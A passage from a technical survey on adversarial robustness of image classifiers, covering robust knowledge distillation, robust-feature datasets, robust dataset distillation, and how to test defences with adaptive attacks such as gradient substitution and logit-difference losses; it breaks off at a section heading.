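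It is also doubtful that this student copied its robustness from its teacher. After its final layer was retrained for CIFAR-10, the MNIST teacher had 33.4% clean accuracy and 0.12% accuracy under PGD, so it had almost no robustness for the student to copy. Gradient matching may work partly by discouraging large, noisy gradients, regardless of the teacher. Training a student with only a penalty on the size of its gradients would test this.

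*How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (Shao, Yi and colleagues, 2021) dropped the discriminator and added gradient matching to a loss that weights true labels and soft labels equally. The accuracy of a MobileNetV2 student with a TRADES WideResNet teacher rose from 5.97% to 17.81% under 20-step PGD, with 93.03% clean accuracy. Goldblum and colleagues had reached 21.69% with the same kinds of teacher and student by leaving out the true labels instead of matching gradients, but their clean accuracy was seven points lower.

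### What equal gradients leave open

Shao and colleagues give a proof that their student is at least as robust as its teacher if it reaches zero loss on every image and both networks are linear throughout the region where the teacher is robust. The argument has a gap. The gradient of the cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x\mathrm{CE}=\sum_{j\ne y}p_j\,\nabla_x(z_j-z_y)$$

If the loss is zero, the true class has probability 1, every *p_j* in the sum is 0, and the gradient vanishes however steep the logits are. The proof separately assumes that this doesn't happen, which contradicts zero loss.

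Even with ordinary probabilities, the formula constrains only a weighted sum of the logits' slopes. Suppose there are three classes, both networks give them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the teacher's logits stay constant under small changes to the image. Such a change could raise the student's second logit steeply and lower its third by the same amount. The two effects cancel in the sum, so the gradients match exactly, but an attacker can still push the image into the second class. Matching the gradient of each logit separately would prevent this, but it would take more computation.

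Curvature is a further problem, because the slope at the clean image may be a poor guide to the loss 8/255 away. Shao and colleagues measured the largest departure from a straight-line prediction of the loss on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Within 8/255, it was 10.3 for a student trained with soft labels alone, 4.9 with gradient matching and 3.0 for a student trained on adversarial samples. Random guessing among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3, so an error of 4.9 is large enough to hide a complete failure. The gradient-matched student mainly lacked linearity, since its gradients were almost as close to the teacher's as those of the adversarially trained student (a distance of 0.59 against 0.57).

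Lee, Cho and Kim (2023), in *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation*, found that networks become steadily less linear around each image during ordinary training but stay nearly linear during adversarial training. They report that matching gradients directly is ineffective. Their alternative, which needs adversarial samples, compares how the student's and teacher's outputs change between two opposite perturbations.

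The benefit can be limited to very small perturbations, as Shao and colleagues found on ImageNet. They fine-tuned a pre-trained vision transformer to match an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and tested both with AutoAttack on 1,000 images. The student's clean accuracy was 77.7%, compared with 63.1% for the teacher. Its robust accuracy was 32.6% at a budget of 0.77/255, which is less than one step of an eight-bit colour value. At 2.55/255, the student's robust accuracy was only 1.1%, while the teacher's was 30.0%.

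### Copying channel maps on mixed images

Awais and colleagues match intermediate features instead. A convolutional layer produces many channels, each of which responds to some pattern across the image. For every channel, their method keeps only the strongest response at any position. The resulting list of numbers, *a*, is the activated channel map. The loss compares normalised maps at the end of each block of layers *i*:

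$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{map}}=\sum_i\left\|\frac{a_i^{T}}{\lVert a_i^{T}\rVert_2}-\frac{a_i^{S}}{\lVert a_i^{S}\rVert_2}\right\|_2^2$$

For example, if three channels peak at 6, 2 and 3 in the teacher and at 3, 1 and 1.5 in the student, the normalised maps are identical and the loss is zero. The student must respond to the same patterns in the same proportions, but its responses can differ in strength and position.

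The training images are mixtures. Mixup draws a random weight *w* between 0 and 1 and blends two images pixel by pixel into *w* *x*₁ + (1 − *w*) *x*₂, with the labels blended in the same proportions. The full loss on these mixtures is

$$\mathcal{L}=0.05\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}}+0.95\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}+5000\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{map}}$$

where the first term is cross-entropy on the blended labels and the second matches soft labels at temperature 10. Mixtures let the student see how the teacher responds between the natural images. Awais and colleagues also prove, for two classes and under further assumptions, that the loss on mixtures bounds the adversarial loss from above.

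In the ablations, the channel maps account for most of the student's robustness. Under PGD, a student trained with the maps alone had 48.38% accuracy. Adding mixup raised this to 52.29%, and adding soft labels as well raised it to 56.65%.

The choice of layers also mattered. Matching only the first layer gave 0.31%, only the middle block 39.37%, and only the last block 33.13%. Matching the middle and last blocks together gave 52.79%. One likely reason is that matching at several depths leaves the student less freedom.

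Reducing each channel to one number helps mainly when the student and teacher architectures differ. When the student was much like the teacher, matching complete feature maps worked almost as well (56.12%). With a shallower, narrower student, matching complete maps gave 41.90%, while matching one number per channel gave 47.18%.

### Copying the penultimate features

Robust Representation Matching, the method of Vaishnavi and colleagues, matches only the features *g* just before the logits:

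$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathrm{CE}(S(x),y)+d\big(g_S(x),\,g_T(x)\big)$$

On CIFAR-10, *d* is based on cosine similarity and λ is 0.005 for the usual threat model. The small cross-entropy term is necessary because nothing else trains the student's final layer. If the two networks have different numbers of features, an extra layer on one of them makes the sizes equal.

Vaishnavi and colleagues chose this layer because an accurate teacher's outputs closely resemble the true labels, while its features carry more information. On CIFAR-10, the student copies 512 numbers per image instead of ten probabilities. In their comparison with a Euclidean perturbation budget of 1, a ResNet-50 student of a ResNet-18 teacher had 46.18% robust accuracy with feature matching and 2.83% with soft labels. However, the loss does not directly limit the student's slopes, and the paper does not prove that matching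 these features makes the student robust.

### The reported results side by side

All results in this table are for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The second-to-last column gives the PGD accuracy of an adversarially trained network with the student's architecture. A dash marks a missing figure.

| What the student copies | Teacher and student | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Same network, adversarial training | Student's training time |
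|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels (Goldblum and colleagues) | TRADES WideResNet, MobileNetV2 | 85.6% | 21.69% (20 steps) | Not run | 46.90% | 5.1 hours |
| Input gradients (Chan and colleagues) | WideResNet from Tiny ImageNet, WideResNet | 88.7% | 43.0% (100 steps) | Not run | 45.3% | 347 seconds per epoch |
| Soft labels and input gradients (Shao and colleagues) | TRADES WideResNet, MobileNetV2 | 93.03% | 17.81% (20 steps) | – | 46.90% | – |
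| Channel maps (Awais and colleagues) | WideResNet-28-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 90.76% | 56.65% (100 steps) | 53.93% | 47.04% | – |
| Penultimate features (Vaishnavi and colleagues) | ResNet-18, ResNet-50 | 80.32% | 48.67% (Auto-PGD, 50 steps) | Not run | 48.38% | 32 minutes |

The papers by Goldblum and colleagues and by Chan and colleagues predate AutoAttack. Shao and colleagues report AutoAttack results only for ImageNet. Vaishnavi and colleagues ran one of AutoAttack's four attacks, Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss.

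The evidence is strongest for matching channel maps. Awais and colleagues reported every part of the test for a smaller student, WideResNet-16-10. Going from 20 to 500 PGD steps lowered its accuracy only from 48.09% to 47.51%, and Square Attack was far weaker than the gradient attacks, as expected. Full AutoAttack left 43.64%, compared with 44.51% for the same network after seven-step adversarial training. The student's clean accuracy was 89.93%, six points higher than the adversarially trained network's, so it lost much less clean accuracy for almost the same robustness. The main student, at 53.93%, is slightly more robust than TRADES on the same architecture (53.08%) but less robust than a stronger form of adversarial training that also perturbs the weights (56.17%).

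The WideResNet-16-10 student's accuracy was 3.7 points lower under full AutoAttack than under the cross-entropy part alone. A similar drop would put the ResNet-50 trained on penultimate features at about 45%, while its teacher had 51.30% under a slightly weaker version of the same attack. Another ResNet-50 reached 49.30% by copying VGG11, a smaller network with 44.11% accuracy. A student could beat its teacher by five points, but the gain should be tested with full AutoAttack before anyone relies on it.

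### Students that are too small

Robustness transfers poorly to a student with much less capacity than its teacher. Awais and colleagues distilled a WideResNet-28-10 (28 layers, ten times the basic number of channels) into smaller networks and compared these students with adversarially trained networks of the same size under a 20-step PGD attack.

| Student | Parameters, relative to teacher | Distilled on clean images | Adversarial training |
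|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 100% | 54.05% | 49.23% |
| WideResNet-28-5 | 25% | 48.75% | 47.74% |
| WideResNet-10-10 | 20% | 6.54% | 44.41% |
| WideResNet-16-5 | 12% | 36.95% | 48.11% |
| WideResNet-28-1 | 1% | 8.67% | 48.27% |

Depth matters as well as size, since the ten-layer student has more parameters than WideResNet-16-5 but far lower robust accuracy. Adversarial training gave each of these architectures more than 44% robust accuracy, so all of them can be robust, but the small students apparently can't reproduce the larger network's features.

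Matching penultimate features has the same limit. With a Euclidean budget of 1, a ResNet-50 teacher produced a ResNet-50 student with 47.54% robust accuracy, a ResNet-18 with 40.56% and a VGG11 with 23.74%. An adversarially trained VGG11 reached 46.08%. This limits the method's use for compressing large robust networks, the usual purpose of distillation. It works better with a small teacher and a larger student.

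### Teachers that are too confident

The most robust teacher available is often a poor choice. Of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, Lee and Chung found 8,979 that none of 60 robustly trained MobileNetV2 networks had learned to classify. The same test found 5,217 images for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10. A large teacher may be confident about images that a small student can't learn robustly, and the student memorises noise to match the teacher on those images.

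Lee and Chung compared two teachers across five distillation methods. One teacher's predictions on the hard images were almost certain, with an average entropy of 0.059, and its students averaged 40.68% accuracy under AutoAttack. The other teacher's predictions were very uncertain, with an entropy of 1.882 (the maximum for ten classes is 2.30), and its students averaged 50.59%. Among the public models they tested, a teacher's robust accuracy was negatively correlated with its student's.

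All these students trained on adversarial samples, so the result may not carry over to clean-image distillation. But the soft-label results of Goldblum and colleagues are consistent with it, and the check is easy to run. A builder can take one adversarially trained network, collect the training images it gets wrong, attack them with ten-step PGD and measure each candidate teacher's average entropy on them. For soft labels, the teacher with the higher entropy is probably the better choice. Feature-matching methods copy the teacher's confidence less directly, and for them the match in capacity may matter more.

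### Who pays for the adversarial samples

Clean-image distillation moves the cost of adversarial training to the teacher, so the saving depends on how many students share it. If the teacher costs *K*, each student costs *C* to distil and adversarially training a student would cost *A*, then distillation is cheaper once the number of students exceeds

$$N=\frac{K}{A-C}$$

Vaishnavi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 teacher in 60 minutes and each ResNet-50 student in 32. Adversarially training a ResNet-50 took 193 minutes with standard speed-ups, so distillation was faster even for a single student. Free adversarial training, which reuses gradients, took 58 minutes, so distillation is faster only when at least three students share a teacher. But free training was less accurate, with 77.74% on clean images and 45.20% under attack. The comparison leaves out single-step adversarial training,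 which takes about twice as much compute per epoch as ordinary training. Training a distilled student takes slightly more compute per epoch than ordinary training, so it could save at most about half.

A teacher that is quick to train also limits the student. On Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, Vaishnavi and colleagues used the small, old network AlexNet to teach a ResNet-50. Training both took 47 hours, compared with 254 for adversarially training the ResNet-50 directly. But the student's clean accuracy was 88.19% instead of 95.47%, and its robust accuracy was 67.90% instead of 84.36%.

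Training a large teacher adversarially may take more time than distilling students from it ever saves. Goldblum and colleagues took 5.1 hours to distil MobileNetV2 and 41.1 hours to train it adversarially, so distillation saved 36 hours per student. Their WideResNet teacher performs about 70 times as many operations per image as the student. If its adversarial training took 70 times as long as the student's, they would have to distil about 80 students to recover that time. The true ratio is probably lower, because small networks use graphics processors inefficiently. A downloaded teacher takes almost no time to obtain, so distillation saves time from the first student.

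Anyone considering clean-image distillation should compare it with fast distillation on adversarial samples. Goldblum and colleagues combined soft labels with free adversarial training and trained a MobileNetV2 in 5.15 hours, about as long as distillation on clean images took. Its accuracy under PGD was 37.07%, compared with 21.69% for the student distilled on clean images, and its clean accuracy was only two points lower.

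One teacher can also serve several datasets, which spreads the compute used to train it over more students. Awais and colleagues used a network adversarially trained on small ImageNet images to teach a CIFAR-100 student through channel maps. The student reached 65.69% clean accuracy and 24.14% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 60.40% and 23.50% for adversarial training directly on CIFAR-100.

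## Building a training set by matching robust features

One can change the training images so that mainly a robust network's features predict the labels, instead of training a student to match those features. Any network can then train on the new images in the ordinary way. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) built such a dataset and reported that networks trained on it were fairly robust. But later researchers used AutoAttack at the usual budget of 8/255 to test networks trained this way, and found almost no robustness. At smaller budgets these networks keep some robustness, but much less than the original robust network has.

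### Changing pixels until the features match

The construction needs an adversarially trained network, in this case a ResNet-50. For each training image *x* with label *y*, Ilyas and colleagues picked another training image at random and changed its pixels to solve

$$\min_{x_r\in[0,1]^d}\lVert g(x_r)-g(x)\rVert_2$$

Here *g* gives the robust network's features just before the logits. On CIFAR-10 the optimisation took 1,000 gradient steps, each moving the image by a fixed distance. The image could change by any amount as long as its colour values stayed valid. The finished image *x_r* received the label *y*, and the process was repeated for every image in the training set.

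Starting from a random image removes features that the robust network doesn't use. Suppose an image has two pixels and the robust network uses only their sum. The target is (0.9, 0.1) and the starting image is (0.2, 0.4). Gradient descent raises both pixels equally until the sum is 1, which gives (0.4, 0.6). The sum now matches the target's, but the difference between the pixels still comes from the starting image, which is unrelated to the label. Training on many such images therefore doesn't teach a network to use the difference, even if the difference predicted the label well in the original data.

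This works only if matching the robust features does not change any other features. This condition holds exactly in the example, but in a deep network the same pixel changes may also affect features that the robust network ignores.

The method also takes a lot of computation. Seven-step adversarial training makes about eight passes through the network per image in each epoch, so building the dataset with 1,000 steps per image is equivalent to roughly 125 epochs of adversarial training. Training the robust network adds to this. The dataset could save computation only if many networks were trained on it.

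### Why the result seemed to blame the data

Ilyas and colleagues used Euclidean budgets of 0.25 and 0.5. These are fairly small compared with a per-pixel budget of 8/255, which allows a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results under PGD.

| Training | Clean | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
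| Ordinary, images matched to a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| The same, starting from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Ordinary, images matched to an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

They also ran PGD for up to 2,500 steps and tried the Carlini-Wagner loss for 1,000 steps. Accuracy at a budget of 0.25 levelled off at about 48% under both.

The last row is a control. Its images were made the same way, but to match the features of a non-robust network, and training on them produced no robustness. Both datasets were used with ordinary training, so the difference had to come from the images. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that adversarial vulnerability is mainly a property of the dataset. In their view, ordinary images contain "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse, and networks learn to use them in ordinary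 training because they improve accuracy.

Another experiment supported this view. Each image was perturbed slightly until an ordinary network assigned it a randomly chosen class, which then became its label. Almost all the labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained on these images still classified 63.3% of the original test images correctly, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that help classify real images. Masked gradients cannot explain this result, because it does not depend on any measurement of robustness.

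### The re-test at 8/255

In *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022) rebuilt the dataset using a ResNet-50 that resisted per-pixel perturbations. They trained four kinds of network on it and attacked the networks at 8/255. The last column shows how the same kinds of network performed after adversarial training on the original images.

| Network | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | AutoAttack after adversarial training |
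|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple convolutional network | 59.15% | 52.91% | 0.00% | 26.18% |
| AlexNet | 51.62% | 25.64% | 0.02% | 18.95% |
| VGG11 | 61.59% | 34.64% | 0.40% | 24.09% |
| ResNet20 | 66.29% | 7.35% | 0.00% | 35.35% |

The PGD result for the simple network was already suspicious, because the attack lowered that network's accuracy by only 6 points but lowered the adversarially trained version's accuracy by 27 points, from 58.07% to 31.49%.

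Tsilivis and colleagues also tested the dataset that Ilyas and colleagues had released, this time with Euclidean budgets close to the original ones. VGG11 did best, with 26.33% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of about 0.25 and 6.94% at about 0.5. The simple network had 10.42% and 0.47%. Some robustness remained at these budgets, but less than Ilyas and colleagues had measured on their ResNet-50.

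### Optimising the images directly

Tsilivis and colleagues had also developed a method of their own, adv-KIP, which chooses training images for the robustness of the classifier they produce. The difficulty is that one would normally have to train a network to find out how a change to its training images affects it. They avoided this with kernel regression, which gives the trained classifier as a formula:

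$$f(x)=K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\,Y$$

*X* is the set of training images, *Y* their labels, and *K* a table of similarities between images. The prediction for a new image is a weighted sum of the training labels. If the similarities are computed with the neural tangent kernel, the formula gives the predictions of an infinitely wide neural network after training. The training images appear in the formula, so one can compute how each of their pixels affects the loss.

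On CIFAR-10, the method starts with 40,000 training images and repeats three steps:

1. Draw another batch of images from the original training set.
2. Attack them with PGD, using the kernel classifier's gradients.
3. Change the pixels and labels of the 40,000 images to lower the classifier's loss on the attacked batch.

The method still runs an inner loop of attacks, but does so while building the dataset. Networks can then train on that dataset without adversarial samples.

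| Network trained on the adv-KIP images | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple convolutional network | 72.10% | 67.03% | 0.00% |
| AlexNet | 68.87% | 49.06% | 0.89% |
| VGG11 | 74.88% | 53.18% | 0.27% |
| ResNet20 | 81.53% | 0.20% | 0.00% |

These networks failed in the same way. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, a simple network's accuracy was 97.17% under 40-step PGD but 0.00% under AutoAttack.

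### Extreme confidence and vanishing gradients

Running the parts of AutoAttack separately reveals the problem. Both columns below are for the simple network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Attack | Released robust-features images | adv-KIP images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.25% | 72.10% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss | 60.02% | 66.33% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR loss | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| FAB | 0.00% | 0.00% |
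| Square Attack | 0.07% | 0.03% |

Three of the four attacks fooled the model on nearly every image. Only the attack on the cross-entropy loss failed, which suggests the same saturation that had protected defensively distilled models.

Tsilivis and colleagues found further evidence of saturation during training. The loss and its gradient with respect to the pixels shrank towards zero on correctly classified test images and grew on misclassified ones. By the end, the networks were extremely confident about almost every test image, whether or not they classified it correctly, whereas an adversarially trained network was less confident than its accuracy justified. For the simple network trained on adv-KIP images, accuracy under PGD began to rise only after about 250 epochs, when the training loss had reached zero. From then on, training could do little to reduce cross-entropy except make the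 network more confident, which fits the saturation explanation well.

They probably made the problem worse by selecting the learning rate and stopping point that gave the highest accuracy under PGD, because this rule favours saturated networks. A search for these settings should use an attack on logit differences instead.

They also tried building the dataset with attacks on the DLR loss, which ignores the scale of the logits. The simple network's accuracy still fell from 64.88% under PGD to 0.00% under AutoAttack. This may be because the change affected only the attack on the kernel classifier, while the network still trained with ordinary cross-entropy and could become as confident as before.

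### The dispute over data augmentation

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) objected in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that Tsilivis and colleagues had trained without data augmentation, the random flips and crops that are standard on CIFAR-10. With augmentation, they found a much smaller gap between accuracy under 1,000-step PGD (14.35%) and under AutoAttack (12.37%), both at a budget of 4/255.

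They then varied the augmentation and measured accuracy under AutoAttack. The robust network behind this dataset resisted Euclidean perturbations, as in the original work.

| Augmentation | Clean | Euclidean budget 0.5 | Per-pixel budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.82% | 8.24% | 4.27% |
| Flips | 79.77% | 14.23% | 8.45% |
| Crops | 80.27% | 18.83% | 12.47% |
| Flips and crops | 81.79% | 19.49% | 12.37% |

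The 19.49% is close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues reported at the same Euclidean budget, also with augmentation. So their original measurement seems roughly right, and the larger failure came from testing different networks at a larger budget.

Augmentation can produce 162 versions of each image, from 81 crop positions with or without a flip. This makes it harder for a network to memorise accidental patterns in individual images, which may explain the higher accuracy under AutoAttack. It should also delay the point at which the training loss reaches zero and the network's confidence starts to grow unchecked, which would explain the smaller gap between PGD and AutoAttack. Training time may matter for the same reason, since Li and colleagues trained for 50 epochs and Tsilivis and colleagues for up to 2,000.

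The results are much more consistent when the budget is the same. The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. The rows for the larger ResNet come from Li and colleagues, and the others from Tsilivis and colleagues.

| Perturbations the source network resists | Augmentation | New network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Flips and crops | Larger ResNet | 12.37% |
| Euclidean | None | Larger ResNet | 4.27% |
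| Euclidean | None | VGG11 | 4.65% |
| Euclidean | None | ResNet20 | 0.05% |
| Per-pixel | Flips and crops | Larger ResNet | 3.52% |
| Per-pixel | None | VGG11 | 3.92% |
| Per-pixel | None | ResNet20 | 0.02% |

Without augmentation, the larger ResNet falls within the range that Tsilivis and colleagues found. VGG11 did better than ResNet20 on both datasets, so the architecture also matters. Surprisingly, the source network that resisted per-pixel perturbations produced the less robust ResNet under a per-pixel attack, even with augmentation.

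None of these networks is robust enough to be useful. A classifier that gave every CIFAR-10 image the same label would keep 10% accuracy under any attack, only slightly less than the best result in the table. Li and colleagues did not test at 8/255, where accuracy would be even lower. When Tsilivis and colleagues doubled the budget from 4/255 to 8/255, accuracy for VGG11 on the released dataset fell from 4.65% to 1.19%. A similar proportional drop would take 12.37% to about 3%.

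Robustness was also low when Li and colleagues trained encoders on the robust images with self-supervised methods and added a classification layer. Contrastive learning, which matches views of the same image and separates different images, kept only 0.23% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. Two methods that learn by reconstructing images did slightly better. Li and colleagues concluded that vulnerability does not come from the data alone and that training must address the network as well.

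Contrastive learning on images containing only non-robust features reached 43% of the accuracy it achieved with ordinary images, compared with 79% for robust features. Non-robust features may therefore be shortcuts that particularly suit supervised training.

The evidence supports a weaker version of the original claim. Changing the images while keeping ordinary training can raise robust accuracy from zero to about 20% at a Euclidean budget of 0.5, so the data affect robustness. But the source network had 70.90% robust accuracy at that budget, so most of its robustness did not transfer.

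Some of the loss comes from the difference between the rebuilt images and ordinary ones. At a budget of 0.25, Ilyas and colleagues' network had 77.33% robust accuracy on its own training images, 62.49% on rebuilt test images and 48.27% on ordinary test images. The rebuilt images also constrain a new network less than a robust teacher would. Direct feature matching penalizes a student for using features that differ from the teacher's, whereas a network trained on images and labels can use any pattern that predicts the labels. Direct matching is the better choice for someone who already has a robust network.

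### Smaller robust datasets since 2024

More recent work combines robustness with dataset distillation, which compresses a training set into a few synthetic images per class. Tsilivis and colleagues had found that compression alone was not enough to make networks robust. However, the benchmark *DD-RobustBench* (2024) reports that networks trained on ordinary distilled CIFAR-10 sets are often more robust than networks trained on the full data, particularly when the sets are very small. This is not much of an advantage, because small sets also give low clean accuracy.

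*Towards Adversarially Robust Dataset Distillation by Curvature Regularization* (2024) adds a penalty on the curvature of the loss, based on a proof that curvature limits the adversarial loss of distilled datasets. Lai, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories*, criticise its evaluation for using relatively weak attacks. Their own method matches a network's weights instead of its features. They adversarially train a network on the full dataset and save its weights θ along the way. They then adjust the synthetic images to minimise

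$$\frac{\lVert\theta^{S}_{t+N}-\theta^{D}_{t+M}\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta^{D}_{t+M}-\theta^{D}_{t}\rVert^2}$$

A student starts from the adversarially trained network's saved weights at time *t* and takes *N* ordinary training steps on the synthetic images, reaching θ^S. The loss compares θ^S with the weights the adversarially trained network reached at time *t* + *M*. The loss's denominator adjusts for how far that network's weights moved.

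Copying the adversarial training run directly did not work, because its weights changed too abruptly for the synthetic images to reproduce. With ten images per class, accuracy under ten-step PGD at 4/255 was 4.80%, lower than the 5.55% from copying ordinary training. Using a running average of the weights raised accuracy to 11.85%.

With one image per class, Lai and colleagues report 35.96% clean accuracy, 14.33% under PGD and 12.21% under AutoAttack, again at 4/255. The AutoAttack figure is only about two points above the accuracy of a classifier that always gives the same answer. Their baseline has higher accuracy under AutoAttack (8.21%) than under ten-step PGD (6.48%), the reverse of what one would expect, so the AutoAttack results need checking.

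*Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) returned to matching features. Its method, C²R, generates adversarial versions of the synthetic images and pulls their features towards those of clean images in the same class, while pushing the features of different classes apart. It concentrates on the images that are easiest to attack. The table compares C²R under AutoAttack with ROME, an earlier robust method, and D⁴M, which isn't designed for robustness, all using 50 CIFAR-10 images per class.

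| Method | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D⁴M | 69.81% | 43.00% | 21.77% | 3.50% |
| ROME | 60.21% | 38.73% | 18.99% | 3.10% |
| C²R | 64.73% | 40.67% | 22.49% | 3.56% |

C²R improves on ROME at every budget but is hardly more robust than D⁴M, whose clean accuracy is five points higher. At 8/255, C²R's accuracy falls to 2.58% under PGD and 0.17% under the Carlini-Wagner attack.

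## Testing a defence trained without adversarial samples

Most of the defences described so far did well in their first test and badly in a later one, as is usual in this field. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) at least partly circumvented seven of nine defences from one machine learning conference. It recommended that every evaluation include an adaptive attack that uses full knowledge of the finished defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks, and no single strategy would have worked on all of them.

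The largest early survey was the re-evaluation with AutoAttack by Croce and Hein. Of 49 models without randomness, 48 had lower robust accuracy than their designers had reported. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. Three of the defences in the survey appear both with and without adversarial training:

| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Reported, without adversarial training | AutoAttack | Reported, with adversarial training | AutoAttack |
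|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of networks trained to make diverse predictions (budget 0.02) | 30.4% | 0.00% | 34.0% | 1.02% |
| Loss that draws features towards fixed class centres (budget 8/255) | 31.4% | 0.00% | 55.0% | 43.48% |
| ME-Net, which reconstructs the image before classifying it (budget 8/255) | 40.8% | 18.2% | 52.8% | 26.3% |

For the first two defences, the table lists the version with lower clean accuracy as the adversarially trained one, which is an assumption. The two versions in the middle row also have different architectures. Even so, nearly all the remaining robustness in that row must come from adversarial training, since the other version had none. ME-Net kept some robustness without adversarial training, but less than half of what its designers had reported.

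The tests work best in a fixed order because each relies on the ones before it. For example, running PGD for a thousand steps is useless if the gradient comes from the wrong function.

### Attack the deployed classifier

The tester should first write a single function that takes raw pixels and returns the final scores, including every filter and averaging step. Its clean accuracy should match the published figure. The attack must then differentiate the whole function. If it differentiates only the network without these steps, it is a transfer attack on the defence, which is probably what happened with the low-frequency student of Nayak and colleagues. Typical signs of this mistake are robust accuracy very close to clean accuracy and higher accuracy under AutoAttack than under plain PGD.

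Every part of the function also needs a useful gradient. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways a defence can spoil the gradient. Some operations have no gradient or cause numerical errors, randomness makes the gradient vary from run to run, and long chains of repeated computation can make it vanish or explode.

Rounding is a simple example of an operation without a useful gradient. If a defence rounds every colour value to a multiple of 32, tiny changes to the image usually have no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attacker can keep the rounding when computing the prediction but ignore it when computing the gradient. For a more complicated operation, the attacker can train a smooth network to approximate it and use that network's gradient.

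Substituting the gradient used in an attack can change the result completely. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) placed image compressors in front of ordinary ImageNet classifiers to try to remove the perturbation. With the Hyperprior compressor, accuracy was 78.73% on clean images and 78.84% under PGD at a budget of 4/255. When the attack took its gradient from an imitation network instead, accuracy fell to 0.98%.

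They also replaced Hyperprior's gradient with random noise, and the attack did no worse than before. Anyone building a defence can run this check in a few minutes. If random directions work as well as the computed gradient, the gradient gives the attack no useful information, and the PGD result is not evidence of robustness.

### Average the gradient over any randomness

If a defence adds noise or is random in some other way, the gradient from one run is a poor estimate of the average gradient. The attacker should compute the gradient several times on the same image and average the results before each step. Suppose the true gradient for one colour value is 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A single gradient has the right sign only 54% of the time. Averaging 20 gradients raises this to 67%, and averaging 100 raises it to 84%.

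AutoAttack's version for randomised defences averages gradients over 20 random runs, which may be too few. The tester can increase the number until accuracy stops falling. If the defence can run with its random choices fixed, attacking that version as well shows whether the randomness was hiding a weakness. The tester also needs to classify each final image several times, because the defence may get it right once by chance.

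### Use a loss that does not saturate

Attacks that maximise a loss based on differences between logits avoid the saturation that protected defensive distillation, so the tester should run one alongside the cross-entropy attack. Much lower accuracy under the logit attack is a sign of saturation. On one network, Croce and Hein measured 79.67% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and 41.16% under the targeted DLR attack. Dividing the logits by a constant made the cross-entropy attack much more effective.

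Saturation can also affect undefended networks. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary classifiers to tell whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. Standard attacks failed on the three convolutional networks because numerical errors turned the gradients into zeros. Mahmood and colleagues knew of no earlier case of gradient masking without a defence. A baseline trained on clean images can therefore look robust for the same reason as the defence it is compared with.

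The usual DLR loss needs a third-highest logit, but the task had only two classes. Modifying the loss to use the difference between the two logits made the attacks work. The targeted version in AutoAttack needs at least four classes, so anyone testing on a task with few classes should check which loss the software runs.

### Add steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling

A practical rule is to double the number of steps until accuracy levels off, then do the same with random restarts. The step size matters as much as the number of steps. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size often stopped improving early, whatever that size was, so running 1,000 steps does not guarantee a strong attack.

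They also noticed that a step of twice the whole budget worked best mainly on networks with masked gradients. A step that large moves the image from one side of the allowed region to the other, so the attack resembles a random search. If it works better than small steps, the gradients are probably unreliable.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends combining the results of all runs image by image. If one attack breaks images 1 to 40 out of 100 and another breaks images 31 to 70, each leaves 60% accuracy, but together they leave 30%. Reporting the lowest accuracy under any single attack, 60%, would double the measured robustness.

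### Attack without the defence's own gradients

Gradient-free and transfer attacks are usually weaker than white-box attacks on a network with reliable gradients. If either is stronger, something is wrong with the gradients.

One network in the survey by Croce and Hein keeps only the strongest activations in each layer and sets the others to zero, so its output changes in jumps. Its designers reported 52.4% robust accuracy. Robust accuracy was 39.99% and 32.34% under the two Auto-PGD attacks and 20.44% under Square Attack, while FAB did not break any images. With twice the queries and ten restarts, Square Attack lowered robust accuracy to 8.0% on 500 images, so the standard AutoAttack result of 18.50% was also too high.

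The success of a transfer attack depends partly on the source network. An undefended network is the easiest to obtain, and it was enough to expose the problem with Oscillatory Predictive Learning. A better source is often the defended network itself, with the component that most interferes with gradients replaced by a smoother one. This modified network shares nearly all the target's weights, so it should have similar weaknesses.

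### Try a very large budget

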